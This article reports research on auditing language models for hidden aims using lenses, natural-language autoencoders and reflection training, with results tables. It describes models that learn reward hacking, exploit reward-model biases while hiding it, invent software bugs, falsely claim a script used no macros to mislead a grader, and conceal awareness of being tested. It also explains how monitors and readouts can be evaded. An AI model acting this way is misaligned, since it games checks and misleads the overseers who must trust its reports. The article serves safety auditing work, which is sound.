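MacDiarmid and colleagues had made the first model by training it on documents about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then on actual coding tasks. It learned reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing the task as intended, and began to misbehave in other ways too. Later safety training improved its behaviour in chat but not in longer coding work. Gurnee and colleagues gave clean and cheating versions of the model an ordinary request for a function that checks credit-card numbers, made the reply start with "I", and read the lens at that word. The lens showed "code" and "request" for the clean version, and "fake", "secretly" and "fraud"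 for the cheating versions.

Across 40 ordinary coding prompts, such words were common in the cheating versions and almost absent in the clean one. They were already common after the model had read the documents, before any training rewarded it for cheating. The documents alone may have given the model the disposition to cheat, or the lens may have partly been showing a subject the model had recently read a lot about. The list of words isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. The words didn't appear on prompts unrelated to coding, so an auditor who tested only ordinary conversation would have missed them.

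The second model, from Marks and colleagues, has the hidden aim of getting high scores from reward models, which rate a model's answers during training. It was trained on text about a fictional Oxford study that lists 52 biases of reward models, such as giving recipes higher scores if they include chocolate. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of these biases and hide this. "Reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 J-lens words even when someone asked the model for 17 times 23. They never appeared in a version without the hidden aim. The logit lens, which omits the J-lens's correction for later layers, showed neither word in the model with the aim. But Gurnee and colleagues knew which words to count. An auditor who didn't would have had to notice them in a list made up mostly of words such as "ai", "chat" and "assistant".

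Fraser-Taliente and colleagues set a harder task, in which the investigator had to find the aim without being told what it was. They gave an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 various tools to investigate a version of this model. The agent won if its report showed that the model knew its own odd habits exploited the biases of reward models. According to Anthropic, agents with NLAs won 12% to 15% of the time without seeing any of the model's training data, while agents without NLAs won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

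That is a real improvement, but with a success rate this low, a search that finds nothing is weak evidence that a model has no hidden aim. The NLA also began as a copy of the model under investigation, so it had learned about the fictional study too. When it described a chocolate recipe as an example of reward-model bias, some of the connection may have come from the NLA itself. The results also depended on the choice of layer, since NLAs for a later layer mentioned individual biases but never reward models.

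Searching the training data could work better than either kind of readout. Agents that could search only the early training text, which contained the fictional study, often found it almost immediately, and NLAs did not help them further.

Gurnee and colleagues also gave J-lens output to an auditing agent, in a different test with 18 claims about six transcripts. On four transcripts, the agent scored about as well as one with NLAs. On a transcript about rewards, it scored 4.5 out of 10, against 10 for the NLA agent, because words such as "reward" and "rejection" didn't show whether the model thought it had achieved a hidden goal. The comparison favours NLAs because the correct answers came from NLA results.

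### Which safeguard fits which level

An auditor who reads a model's outputs can find only the knowledge the model expresses, and the model's statements may be wrong or insincere.

The auditor has more options when the model could report what it knows. Asking in several ways takes the least effort, and honesty training can make the answers more reliable. The auditor can also use the J-lens and NLAs to choose questions and check the answers. If the lens shows "fake" while a model writes a bug report, the auditor can ask the model whether the bug is real and inspect the code.

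Honesty training can't help with information that a model is unable to put into words. Rewarding the model for reporting such information could teach it to guess plausibly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a backdoor whose trigger the model can't name. An NLA might miss such a trigger, though other methods may detect it. In these cases the auditor needs a probe trained on labeled examples, and an intervention to show that the model uses what the probe finds.

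| Level | Suitable safeguards | Main way they fail |
|---|---|---|
| Expressed | Monitor the output and the reasoning text | The model's statements are mistaken or misleading |
| Unexpressed but verbalizable | Ask in several ways; train for honesty; use a lens or an NLA to suggest and check questions | The question prompts a new inference, or training has taught the model to conceal the answer |
| Non-verbalizable latent | Train probes on known cases; change the activations and observe behaviour | The probe detects something else, or nobody knows what to look for |

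An auditor who hasn't established the level of the model's knowledge should start with the safeguards that take fewer resources, but not stop there. In the Mythos 5 incident, for example, Anthropic found that monitors reading the model's reasoning would have missed the behaviour, because the reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. Monitors that could block actions as they happened caught it reliably.

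### Training what a model would say if asked

If a model reasons with the same representations it uses to report, changing what it would say about a situation should also change how it acts in that situation. Gurnee and colleagues tested this prediction on Claude Haiku 4.5 with a method they call counterfactual reflection training.

The researchers collected 10,000 tasks, most of which required an agent to take many steps, and stopped the model partway through each. They then added a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" To produce a good answer, they showed the model 20 principles from the constitution Anthropic wrote to describe how Claude should behave, and asked it to reflect on the task. They then removed the principles and trained the model only on the reflection. The training never rewarded the model for acting honestly in the task.

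Afterwards, they tested the model without asking it to reflect. In one test, it had to summarise 27 transcripts in which an agent had failed to find a software bug and invented one. A score of 0 meant that the model admitted this, and 1 that it presented the bug as real. The other test used 100 role-plays with a deceptive instruction hidden in the prompt, such as to overstate a client's legal risk. A score of 0 meant that the model refused and told the user, and 1 that it carried out the instruction.

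After training, the J-lens showed more words such as "ethical", "honestly" and "truth" before the model had written anything. The researchers removed the directions for these words, 176 in the first test and 63 in the second, to see whether the improvement depended on them.

| Dishonesty score | Invented bugs | Deceptive instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| After training | 0.07 | 0.05 |
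| Before training, directions removed | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| After training, directions removed | 0.22 | 0.23 |

For invented bugs, removing the directions undid most of the improvement and left the untrained model unchanged, which is strong evidence that the trained model's honesty depended on them. The second result is weaker than it looks because the removal also made the untrained model more deceptive. The fair comparison is therefore between 0.48 and 0.23. That leaves a gap of 0.25 out of the original 0.33, so about three quarters of the improvement didn't depend on the removed words.

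Both tests show that training what a model would say can change what it does. They don't show how specific the link is, since any training on thoughtful text about honesty might help somewhat. It would be useful to compare a model trained on the same reflections attached to unrelated tasks. Gurnee and colleagues also say they don't know how broadly the method generalises. The method taught the model to apply ethical principles, which is a different problem from getting a model to reveal an aim it has learned to hide.

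### How reliance on a readout could backfire

A model can do well-practised tasks without using the reportable part of its activations. Sonnet, for example, placed line breaks without any count appearing in the J-lens. Gurnee and colleagues warn that misbehaviour could become automatic in the same way. A model that had cheated on thousands of coding tasks might cheat again without anything like "fake" appearing in the J-lens. A plan could also escape notice if its central idea has no single-token name.

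Using a readout in training can also make it less useful for audits. Suppose developers penalised a model whenever the lens showed "fraud". The model could reduce the penalty either by giving up fraud or by encoding it in a form that the lens doesn't detect, and the second would leave auditors worse off than before. The commentary *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* raises this worry about rewarding models for harmless-looking descriptions of their activations.

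Reflection training deliberately changes what the lens shows, though it doesn't penalise a readout. If "honest" appears in the lens after such training, the model may be about to be honest, or it may only have learned to think of the word in such situations. An auditor would have to check whether the word still predicts behaviour.

### The case for relying on these tools, and the case against

The best argument for using these tools is that they have revealed information missing from models' outputs. While Anthropic was training Claude Mythos Preview, the model used a macro in a task that prohibited macros and added a line to its script claiming it had used none. Its visible text contained no reasoning about a grader, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that NLA descriptions referred to the line as a way to mislead a grader. The J-lens also needs so little compute that auditors can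 run it over many transcripts and flag some for human review.

NLA descriptions contain false claims, results depend on the layer, and no method reliably detected recognition on individual prompts in the one model that supplied a label. The published evidence comes largely from Anthropic, which develops the models and several of the tools. These are stronger reasons not to use a readout to clear a model than not to use it to flag a problem. An auditor can follow up a flagged problem with questions, a search of the training data or an intervention, but a readout that flags nothing gives them nothing to check.

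System cards, the reports companies publish on their tests of new models, now include this kind of evidence. Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview has sections on measuring unstated evaluation awareness and on suppressing the model's internal representation of it. In June, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 often recognised tests or reasoned about being graded, and didn't always say so. Anthropic's interpretability work also indicated that the model was aware of breaking rules while it did so. According to Digital Applied (2026), a vendor's summary of that card, the model had hidden awareness of being graded in about 24% of training episodes in coding environments where cheating the grader was a high risk. About 6% involved active exploitation.

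Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 discusses analyses of the model's internals in its section on how reliable the alignment assessment is. It also reports that Mythos 5.1 is among the most capable models Anthropic has tested at controlling what appears in its reasoning text and at completing covert side tasks undetected. Anthropic takes this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor, which makes methods that don't depend on its words more valuable. Anthropic has also agreed to let METR, an outside evaluation group, independently investigate the hacking incidents, with access to additional transcripts and to employees, who may share confidential information.
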